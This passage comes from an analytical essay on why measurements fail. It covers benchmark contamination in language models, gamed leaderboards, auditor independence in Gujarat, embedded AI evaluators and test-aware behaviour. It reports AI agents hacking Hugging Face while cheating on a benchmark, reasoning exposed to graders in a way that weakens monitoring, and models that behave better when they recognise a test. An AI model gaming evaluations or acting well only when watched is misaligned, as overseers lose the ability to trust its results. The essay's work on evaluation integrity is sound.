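| CIFAR-10, simple older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
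| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

On the new tests made by Recht and colleagues, each extra point a model had scored on the old test corresponded on average to 1.1 extra points for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The rankings barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and found that they could almost exactly recover the old ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest images they had collected. Their argument rules out damage that grows with tuning, but it does not rule out an equal loss for every model.

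Recht's team tried to match the new ImageNet images to the old ones by how readily annotators agreed with each label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured that agreement again in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and found that the matching had introduced a statistical bias. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, and reuse of the test set can account for at most that remainder.

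Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the public and private scores were nearly equal. Among the best submissions, the public score was sometimes too high, but usually by less than one percentage point. The few clear exceptions were competitions with obvious defects, such as a public test set of only 90 items, or one of about 4,000 items that came from just seven people.

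The busiest of these contests had 35,247 submissions and a public test set of 249,344 items. If one attacker had sent all those submissions to a yes-or-no test of that size, a majority vote of them would have raised the score by about 12 points. In the actual contest, even the top tenth of submissions showed little sign of overfitting.

Reuse did have some effect. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce each gap between public and private scores. Gaps too large for chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as one would expect if participants were adapting to the public test. The gaps were still too small to matter much. Similarly, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which examines automated searches for the best training settings, found no overfitting to the validation score in about 60%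 of runs and at least some in the rest.

The worst case is rare, probably because few participants behave like attackers. Blum and Hardt note that analysts who use a holdout set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are effectively applying the Ladder algorithm to their own models. Theory also suggests that overfitting through reuse is harder when a question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the findings of both studies as deeply surprising and emphasizes how well the rankings held up.

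### Language models can meet the questions in training

Kaggle's participants never saw the hidden labels, and the image models mostly learned from fixed training sets. But large language models learn from text from across the internet, which may include the benchmark (a standard test that many developers use to compare models), its answers and years of discussion about both. This contamination can do far more damage than leakage through scores, because the model may learn the answer to a particular question directly.

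Information about a test set can also reach a model in several ways. *BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes between shared sources for training and test examples, near-duplicates of test items in the training data, and repeated queries to the same holdout set. Simple filters remove training text that matches a test question word for word, but they miss paraphrases.

More careful filters are now available. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of comparison can show that the new tasks don't repeat the tests, but not what a model learned in any earlier stage of training.

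### GSM1k

The best-known attempt to measure the damage is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from a language model, and called the new set GSM1k.

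The new problems were designed to match the difficulty of those in GSM8k. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

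Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. An 8% gap is several times the sampling error for tests of this size. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and so did several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. But the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

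Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so having seen the old ones makes little difference, than that the company had protected only its largest model from contamination. If they are right, the training data is still contaminated, but the score is no longer misleading as a measure of school arithmetic.

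Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memorisation explained the gaps. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training, and models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8k test questions tended to have larger gaps. But the relationship was only moderate. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their published training data included a few GSM8k problems. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with rewards for correct reasoning steps, had one of the largest gaps, even though it didn't assign an especially high probability to the test questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had passed on information about the correct chains of reasoning.

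These results are from summer 2024, on a test where the best models already scored close to the maximum. They are weak evidence about current models on harder benchmarks, where memorised answers can raise a score by more.

### Practising the type of task

Math-Shepherd shows that a model's score may become inflated even if the model never sees the test questions. Developers know what the popular benchmarks look like, so they can collect similar problems, teach the expected answer format and release whichever stage of training scores best. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and say in their title that it "confounds evaluation and emergence", where emergence means the sudden appearance of a new ability as models grow.

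A contamination filter won't catch this, because none of the practice problems is on the test. It isn't cheating either, since a model trained on school arithmetic may really be better at school arithmetic, just as Kentucky's pupils may have learned what the state test covered. The comparison becomes misleading when one model has had more of this practice than another and readers take the difference in scores as a difference in general ability. Suppose two equally able models would each score 60% on a new type of problem, and practice adds 10 points. If only one is trained on similar problems, it scores 70% and appears to be the better model, but the other could catch up with a little training.

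GSM1k would not detect most of this effect, because its problems are deliberately of the same type as the old ones, and a model that had practised that type would do well on both. New questions of the same type can show that a model has memorised the old ones, but detecting that its skill is narrow requires a different kind of test.

### Testing many variants in private

On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, visitors type in their own questions and vote for the better of two answers, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that large companies still gained an advantage, because the operators let a few of them privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

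If those 27 versions had been equally good, the best-looking one would have scored about two standard errors above its true level, or 20 rating points if the standard error was 10. The versions presumably differed, in which case Meta was also selecting for whatever Arena voters liked, and more votes wouldn't remove this second effect. Meta was using a check to select, as in MacDermott's example, but readers of the ranking couldn't see how many candidates had failed.

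*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. A developer can train on such data to learn what visitors ask and which answers they prefer. In an experiment, a limited amount of extra Arena data raised performance on ArenaHard, a test set of the same kind of questions, by up to 112% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 10% to 21%. This shows that the data are valuable, but not how much they improved any company's ranking.

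### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from a real fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that experts had checked for fairness. This subset became a standard measure of programming ability.

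OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two separate faults. Experienced engineers examined the 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's older models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a new function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

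OpenAI also checked for contamination by using GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce both when given only a task's identification number. The projects and their repairs are public, and many developers train on such code, so these results don't show that any developer trained on the benchmark deliberately.

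The two faults interact. An unfair test rejects a correct repair unless it includes a detail that the problem description omits, and a model that has seen the original repair may know that detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, a test required a setting that the description didn't make clear, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the setting.

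The flawed problems also limit how high a model can score without having seen them. There are 82 of them (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the benchmark, so such a model would score about 84% even if it solved every fair problem. The best published score had already reached 80.9%. Near the limit, a developer can gain more from a model's exposure to the answers than from improving its programming.

For its audit, OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It didn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score, and its claim that gains increasingly reflect exposure is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, though it also published the evidence against its own model.

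### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. Later in 2026, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

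An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults resembled the earlier ones, but an important new one was tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks.

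The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The faults were there from the start, so they don't explain the rise by themselves, but they make the final score puzzling. Even without counting the tasks with weak tests, the engineers thought about 25% of the benchmark was broken in ways that should make a good repair fail or send a model in the wrong direction. To score 80.3%, the leading model must have passed some of these tasks, amounting to at least 5% of the benchmark. The model may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or seen the original repairs, or the engineers may have been too strict. OpenAI's second audit looked for faulty tasks rather than contamination, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

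### Telling the causes apart

A rising benchmark score can come from better models, lost independence or faulty items, and the remedies differ:

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | What would help to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to questions or answers | Raises it, more for some models than for others | New questions of the same type and difficulty |
| Practice on the type of task | Raises it, partly through real skill | A different test of the same ability |
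| Choosing the best of many versions | Raises it slightly | Retesting the chosen version |
| Items that reject correct answers | Lowers it and creates a ceiling | Experts who examine failed attempts |
| Items that accept wrong answers | Raises it | Experts who examine successful attempts |
| Real progress | Raises it | Similar gains on new and different tests |

Keeping a benchmark secret would prevent most exposure, but its tests could still be unfair, and outsiders would have more trouble noticing. Correcting every test in a public benchmark would not remove the repairs from anyone's training data.

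Faulty tests and exposure to test answers can together also reverse a ranking. Suppose 16 of 100 tasks have tests that reject correct repairs. Model A was never exposed to the benchmark and solves 90% of the fair tasks, so it scores about 76%. Model B solves only 85% of the fair tasks but has memorized enough to pass half of the unfair ones, so it scores about 79% and ranks higher despite being the weaker programmer. The image classifiers kept their rankings because the new images were harder for all of them in much the same way. Exposure to test answers varies between language model developers, so the earlier finding that rankings survive heavy reuse is weak evidence that language model rankings do too.

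## Separating those who measure from those who are measured

Meta could withdraw the Chatbot Arena scores it disliked, and Texas teachers gave the state exam to their own pupils. In both cases, the people being measured did part of the work of measuring. Any independent check involves at least six jobs, and outsiders may do only one of them even when the check looks independent.

| Job | What can go wrong if the measured party does it | Example |
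|---|---|---|
| Designing the check | It picks questions that it already does well on | American school districts chose which commercial test to buy |
| Drawing the sample | It leaves out cases that would lower the score | English police forces decided which victims were too vulnerable to telephone |
| Running the check | It helps, alters answers or repeats a bad run | Texas teachers supervised their own pupils |
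| Paying for it | It replaces a strict examiner with a lenient one | Factories in Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors |
| Seeing individual items and results | It prepares for those items | Contractors in Texarkana taught the answers to particular questions |
| Deciding what follows | It ignores a bad result or lowers the pass mark | AI developers decide whether a failed safety test delays a release |

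Some of the jobs involved in a check matter more than others, because whoever pays can usually put pressure on the people who do the rest. A factory that hires its own auditor may therefore get favourable readings without altering any itself. Moving a job to another body protects the check only from whoever held the job before. For example, police forces never ran the national crime survey, so its transfer from the Home Office to the Office for National Statistics mainly removed a conflict of interest for ministers.

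### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on separation comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked for two years with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

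As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

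The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, picked at random, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors. In the first year, everyone received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
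3. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These colleges were not allowed to audit such plants themselves.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

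Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system. Nobody warned those plants' auditors, the regulator never received the readings, and nobody's pay depended on them. The researchers could therefore use the readings to judge the old system.

That system produced false readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in boiler smoke), but re-checks showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

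| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| False compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

(False compliance here is the share of readings within the limit according to auditors, minus the share according to the re-checks. The 5% subtracts the reform's estimated effect, 23 percentage points, from the 29% under the old system.)

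Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants where the researchers had assigned them. The same firms behaved differently when someone else appointed and paid them, so the reform didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. Much of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, since those plants had long records of violations.

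The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and generally stayed above the limit. This fits the way the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so the value of more honest measurement depended on the regulator's willingness to act.

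### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the randomised experiment measured only their combined effect. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have been useless alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the bill. An assigned auditor on a higher fee could take the money and keep inventing figures if nobody re-checked them.

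The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, so the first year was a randomised trial of the other three parts together. Auditors at the treated plants already reported more pollution that year, which the bonus can't explain. Reported pollution at these plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped too, but the comparison isn't randomised, and something else that changed at the treated plants that January could have caused the jump.

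The bonus also turned the re-check into a target for auditors. They could earn the bonus by measuring carefully, or by finding out what the colleges had measured and copying it. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might begin to collude if the scheme lasted longer than two years. They tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the estimate rests mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does.

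### NAEP and the dispute of 2001

Auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could close a plant, so the reform had to keep measurements honest when the stakes were high. The American NAEP tests also separate those who measure from those who are measured, but Congress has also kept their stakes low.

The National Assessment Governing Board, which Congress created in 1988, decides what NAEP covers. A federal statistical agency runs the programme through contractors, with federal money. The contractors draw a random sample of schools and of pupils within them, and each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions. NAEP produces no results for individual schools, so a head teacher has nothing to gain from preparing a class for the test. Local school staff gave the state-level tests until 2002, when the contractors' staff took over. Schools still have some influence over which pupils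 with disabilities take part, which led to the dispute over Kentucky's reading scores.

In January 2001 President George W. Bush proposed that states test every child yearly from grade 3 to grade 8. A sample of pupils in every state would also take NAEP each year to confirm the gains that states reported on their own tests. States that made progress would receive bonuses, and states that failed could lose some of their federal money for administration. That would have given state officials a reason to care about NAEP scores much as they cared about scores on their own tests.

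Some conservatives feared that a federal test tied to money would become a national curriculum, because states would start teaching what it covered. Testing specialists worried that states would align their lessons with NAEP and so spoil it as an outside check. A state could also lose money despite real progress on material that NAEP hardly covered. The House of Representatives voted to let states use a different test for confirmation, which would have allowed them to choose their own check.

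The No Child Left Behind Act, which Bush signed in January 2002, kept the comparison with NAEP but dropped the rewards and penalties tied to states' scores. States that wanted federal money for poor pupils had to take part in NAEP's reading and mathematics tests every two years. The law also forbids federal officials to use NAEP data to reward or punish individual pupils, teachers, schools or school districts. A committee of the Governing Board concluded in 2002 that NAEP could give evidence about the general trend in a state's results but could not strictly validate them.

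The compromise made possible the measurements of score inflation since 2009, which would mean much less if states had been earning bonuses on both tests. But it also lets a state with inflated scores ignore the discrepancy. Under the Bush plan, NAEP would have had more force, but its results would probably have become less informative before long.

### Jobs that AI developers keep for themselves

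AI developers generally do most of the six jobs themselves, though they sometimes separate the jobs inside the company. The most important case involves a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well. If the grader can read the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that raises its score. Training would then have shaped the same reasoning that a monitor later checks for misconduct.

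OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This keeps the reasoning available as a check, provided the software hides it from the graders as intended.

At Anthropic, the separation failed by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the company's second such incident. Redwood Research thinks the error significantly reduces confidence that this model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. It also notes that Anthropic was not relying much on the reasoning in its risk assessment, so protecting it from the training signal was not a top priority.

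The damage depends on what the graders rewarded. In the scheme of Kaufmann and colleagues, a grader whose rewards have nothing to do with concealment would do little harm even if it read everything. But the incidents expose a weakness of separation within a single company. The separation may be only a setting in a training program, which a programming error can undo, whereas no programming error could have made a factory in Gujarat resume paying its own auditor.

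Epoch AI, a research institute, designed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and commissioned mathematicians to write them. OpenAI, whose own models were tested on the problems, paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch's contract had prevented it from doing so earlier, and some of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding and access. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that it was keeping a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen.

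OpenAI had therefore paid for the check, seen its problems and run the test that produced the headline score. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The two tests differed in model version, amount of computation and selection of problems, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each difference contributed. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't stop a developer from using them to choose between versions of a model.

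Anthropic's measure of its own research automation separates the measurer from the measured even less. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and said its own models made the ratings. If a model overrates work like its own, the figure would be too high. A newer rater might also apply the categories differently from an older one, which would distort the trend. Outside experts could test for both problems by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

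### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The promises followed the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.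 Apollo, which tests models for covert disobedience, wanted to do this work itself, but the argument doesn't depend on who does it.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

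Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may well meet that standard as a firm, but the people who run its joint business group with Anthropic have more to lose from a critical report. In the same update, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish its results.

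OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this behaviour. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which could let an outsider verify what information the graders receive. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

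The terms leave OpenAI with much of the control over what Apollo can examine and publish. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to hide anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful, but an evaluator who can't see a document will struggle to tell why the company withheld it.

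OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can suggest names, but if anyone else approaches its researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The police forces that decided which victims to telephone had similar control. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

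Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. A list of approved contacts won't help if the people on it are afraid too.

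Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He also thinks the arrangement falls clearly short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Both judgments seem right. The agreements give outsiders more than they had in 2025 but also let OpenAI shape what they find.

### Access as a form of payment

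Critics of outside evaluation tend to complain either that evaluators see too little to judge a company or that they become too friendly with it to judge fairly. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because evaluators usually get to see more by staying on good terms with the company.

Access does produce findings. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents, one at Anthropic and one, with a colleague from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. Both exposed new vulnerabilities that outsiders could hardly have found, because the monitoring systems aren't public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and a developer cooperated in 12 of them. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

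METR refuses payment from AI companies, which removes the most obvious route to capture. It also says it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its money comes from philanthropy, with commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. But it uses large amounts of free computation that the companies provide.

Refusing money from the companies being evaluated doesn't remove an evaluator's dependence on them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. None of the four had the right to approve the public report, but METR writes that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and many smaller judgments. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly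 defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Any participant could also withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information. Four companies appear in the report, and a reader cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left. METR stands by its conclusions. The omissions it describes sound minor, but only METR and the companies can judge how minor they were.

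The terms have improved, though. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect whether the models went on sale.

A more thorough remedy would follow the Gujarat reform. An outside body could assign evaluators to AI companies, pay them a fixed fee from a common fund and send a second team to repeat a sample of the work. Evaluators would then have no reason to be lenient in the hope of being invited back. But evaluating an AI company takes far more preparation than sampling a factory's wastewater, and only a handful of organisations can do it, so random assignment would have few evaluators to draw from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time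 to learn a client's business. They also expect auditors in a market with few firms to guard their reputations more carefully, but note that American financial reporting still needed regulators' oversight to stay reliable.

AI companies can decline outside assessments for now, because the White House accord under which several of them promised such assessments in September 2026 is voluntary. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of the developers its law covers. Audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's plants, and a plant that submitted none risked losing its water and electricity. The audits that plants submitted were still mostly false about particulates, because each plant could hire, pay and replace its auditor.

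## Secrecy and unpredictable timing

The college staff who re-checked pollution readings in Gujarat arrived unannounced, so the plants couldn't prepare for them. An outside examiner who follows a published timetable, or asks questions that everyone has already seen, gives up much of that advantage. The people who run a check can hide four things from the party they measure:

| What they hide | What this prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
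|---|---|---|
| The items | Memorising answers, or studying only the tested topics | Practising the same type of question |
| The scoring rule | Concentrating on whatever counts most | Tricks that raise every measure at once |
| The time of measurement | Behaving well only on the day | Behaving well once an inspection has visibly begun |
| The fact that a measurement is happening | Putting on a show for the examiner | Exploiting flaws in the questions or the scoring |

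### Air monitors with a published calendar

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulates in outdoor air, and a network of more than 1,200 sites measures them. Most sites use filters that staff must collect and send to a laboratory. In 1993 the EPA put the yearly cost of a site at about $41,000 for daily readings and $21,000 for one reading every six days. To save money, it lets many sites measure only one day in six. These sites all follow the same calendar, which the EPA posts on its website before the year begins. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so local officials have good reason to want clean air on those days.

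To find out what happened on the other five days, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. He matched its readings from 2001 to 2013 with 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties. The satellite is a poor substitute for a monitor because it takes one snapshot a day, covers squares 10 kilometres wide and measures the whole column of air below it, whereas a monitor usually samples the air at one spot for 24 hours. But it is still a good check on the monitoring schedule's effect on pollution, because there is no reason for its errors to grow or shrink every sixth day.

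The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly the same on each of the other five days. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month were above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit.

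Zou ran several comparisons to rule out coincidence. More than 800 monitors of hazardous pollutants mostly followed the same calendar but weren't used to enforce a legal limit, and they showed no gap. Sites that measured every day had no gap either. In the areas around 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure, because pollution rose on the dates when the monitor would have been running. This also suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

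A single factory could hardly have produced this pattern, and Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate it. Cities were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. But the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so warnings can't account for much of the gap. Large gaps were more common where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they have room to shift production between days.

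The effect on the official figures is usually small. If ground-level particulates follow the satellite's measure, a gap of 1.6% makes a county's recorded average about 1.3% too low. A gap of 7% would make it about 5.5% too low, so a county with a true average of 15.8 micrograms would record 14.9 and pass. But the county would have to keep up that gap all year, and Zou found gaps of that size only after bad months.

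Zou doubts that a random schedule, the obvious remedy, would stay secret, because staff need the dates in advance to plan their work and local governments might pass them on. Measuring more often may work without secrecy. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them too.

Secret timing also offers little protection if the measured party controls the instrument, because officials who can switch off a monitor when the air is bad don't need to know the schedule. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

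### Cars and models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test without knowing its date. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed, published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and it ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. Zou cites the scandal to show what polluters can do when they can anticipate monitoring. He also lists road tests of diesel cars, which Thompson and colleagues published in 2014, among the rare cases in which researchers compared their own measurements with the regulator's.

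Volkswagen's software would have detected a surprise laboratory test as easily as a scheduled one, so random test dates would not have exposed the company. The road tests did because the software treated them as ordinary driving.

AI models can sometimes recognise tests as well. A test scenario may be implausibly neat, involve a company that doesn't exist, or come with a folder containing only the files needed for the task. A model trained on many tests and discussions of tests may respond to these signs by behaving better than it would with a real user. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a model could acquire this habit without anyone intending it. If training rewards good conduct mainly in situations that look like tests, the model's good conduct may come to depend on that resemblance.

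Test recognition can badly damage a check that developers use for selection. In MacDermott's example, suppose half of the misaligned models recognise the test and behave well during it. The share of misaligned models that pass rises from 10% to about 55%, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 15%.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests. They can also monitor models in ordinary use, much like measuring air quality every day. If the monitoring is constant, a model gains nothing by telling tests from real work. But monitoring in use catches misconduct only after it has affected somebody, so it can't replace testing for the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. It is also hard to verify that a test is realistic enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

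### When to announce what will be tested

Keeping a test's content secret can backfire. If the test covers only a small part of a subject, people may decide that preparing for it isn't worth the effort. Lazear (2006) makes this argument using the example of speeding drivers in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*.

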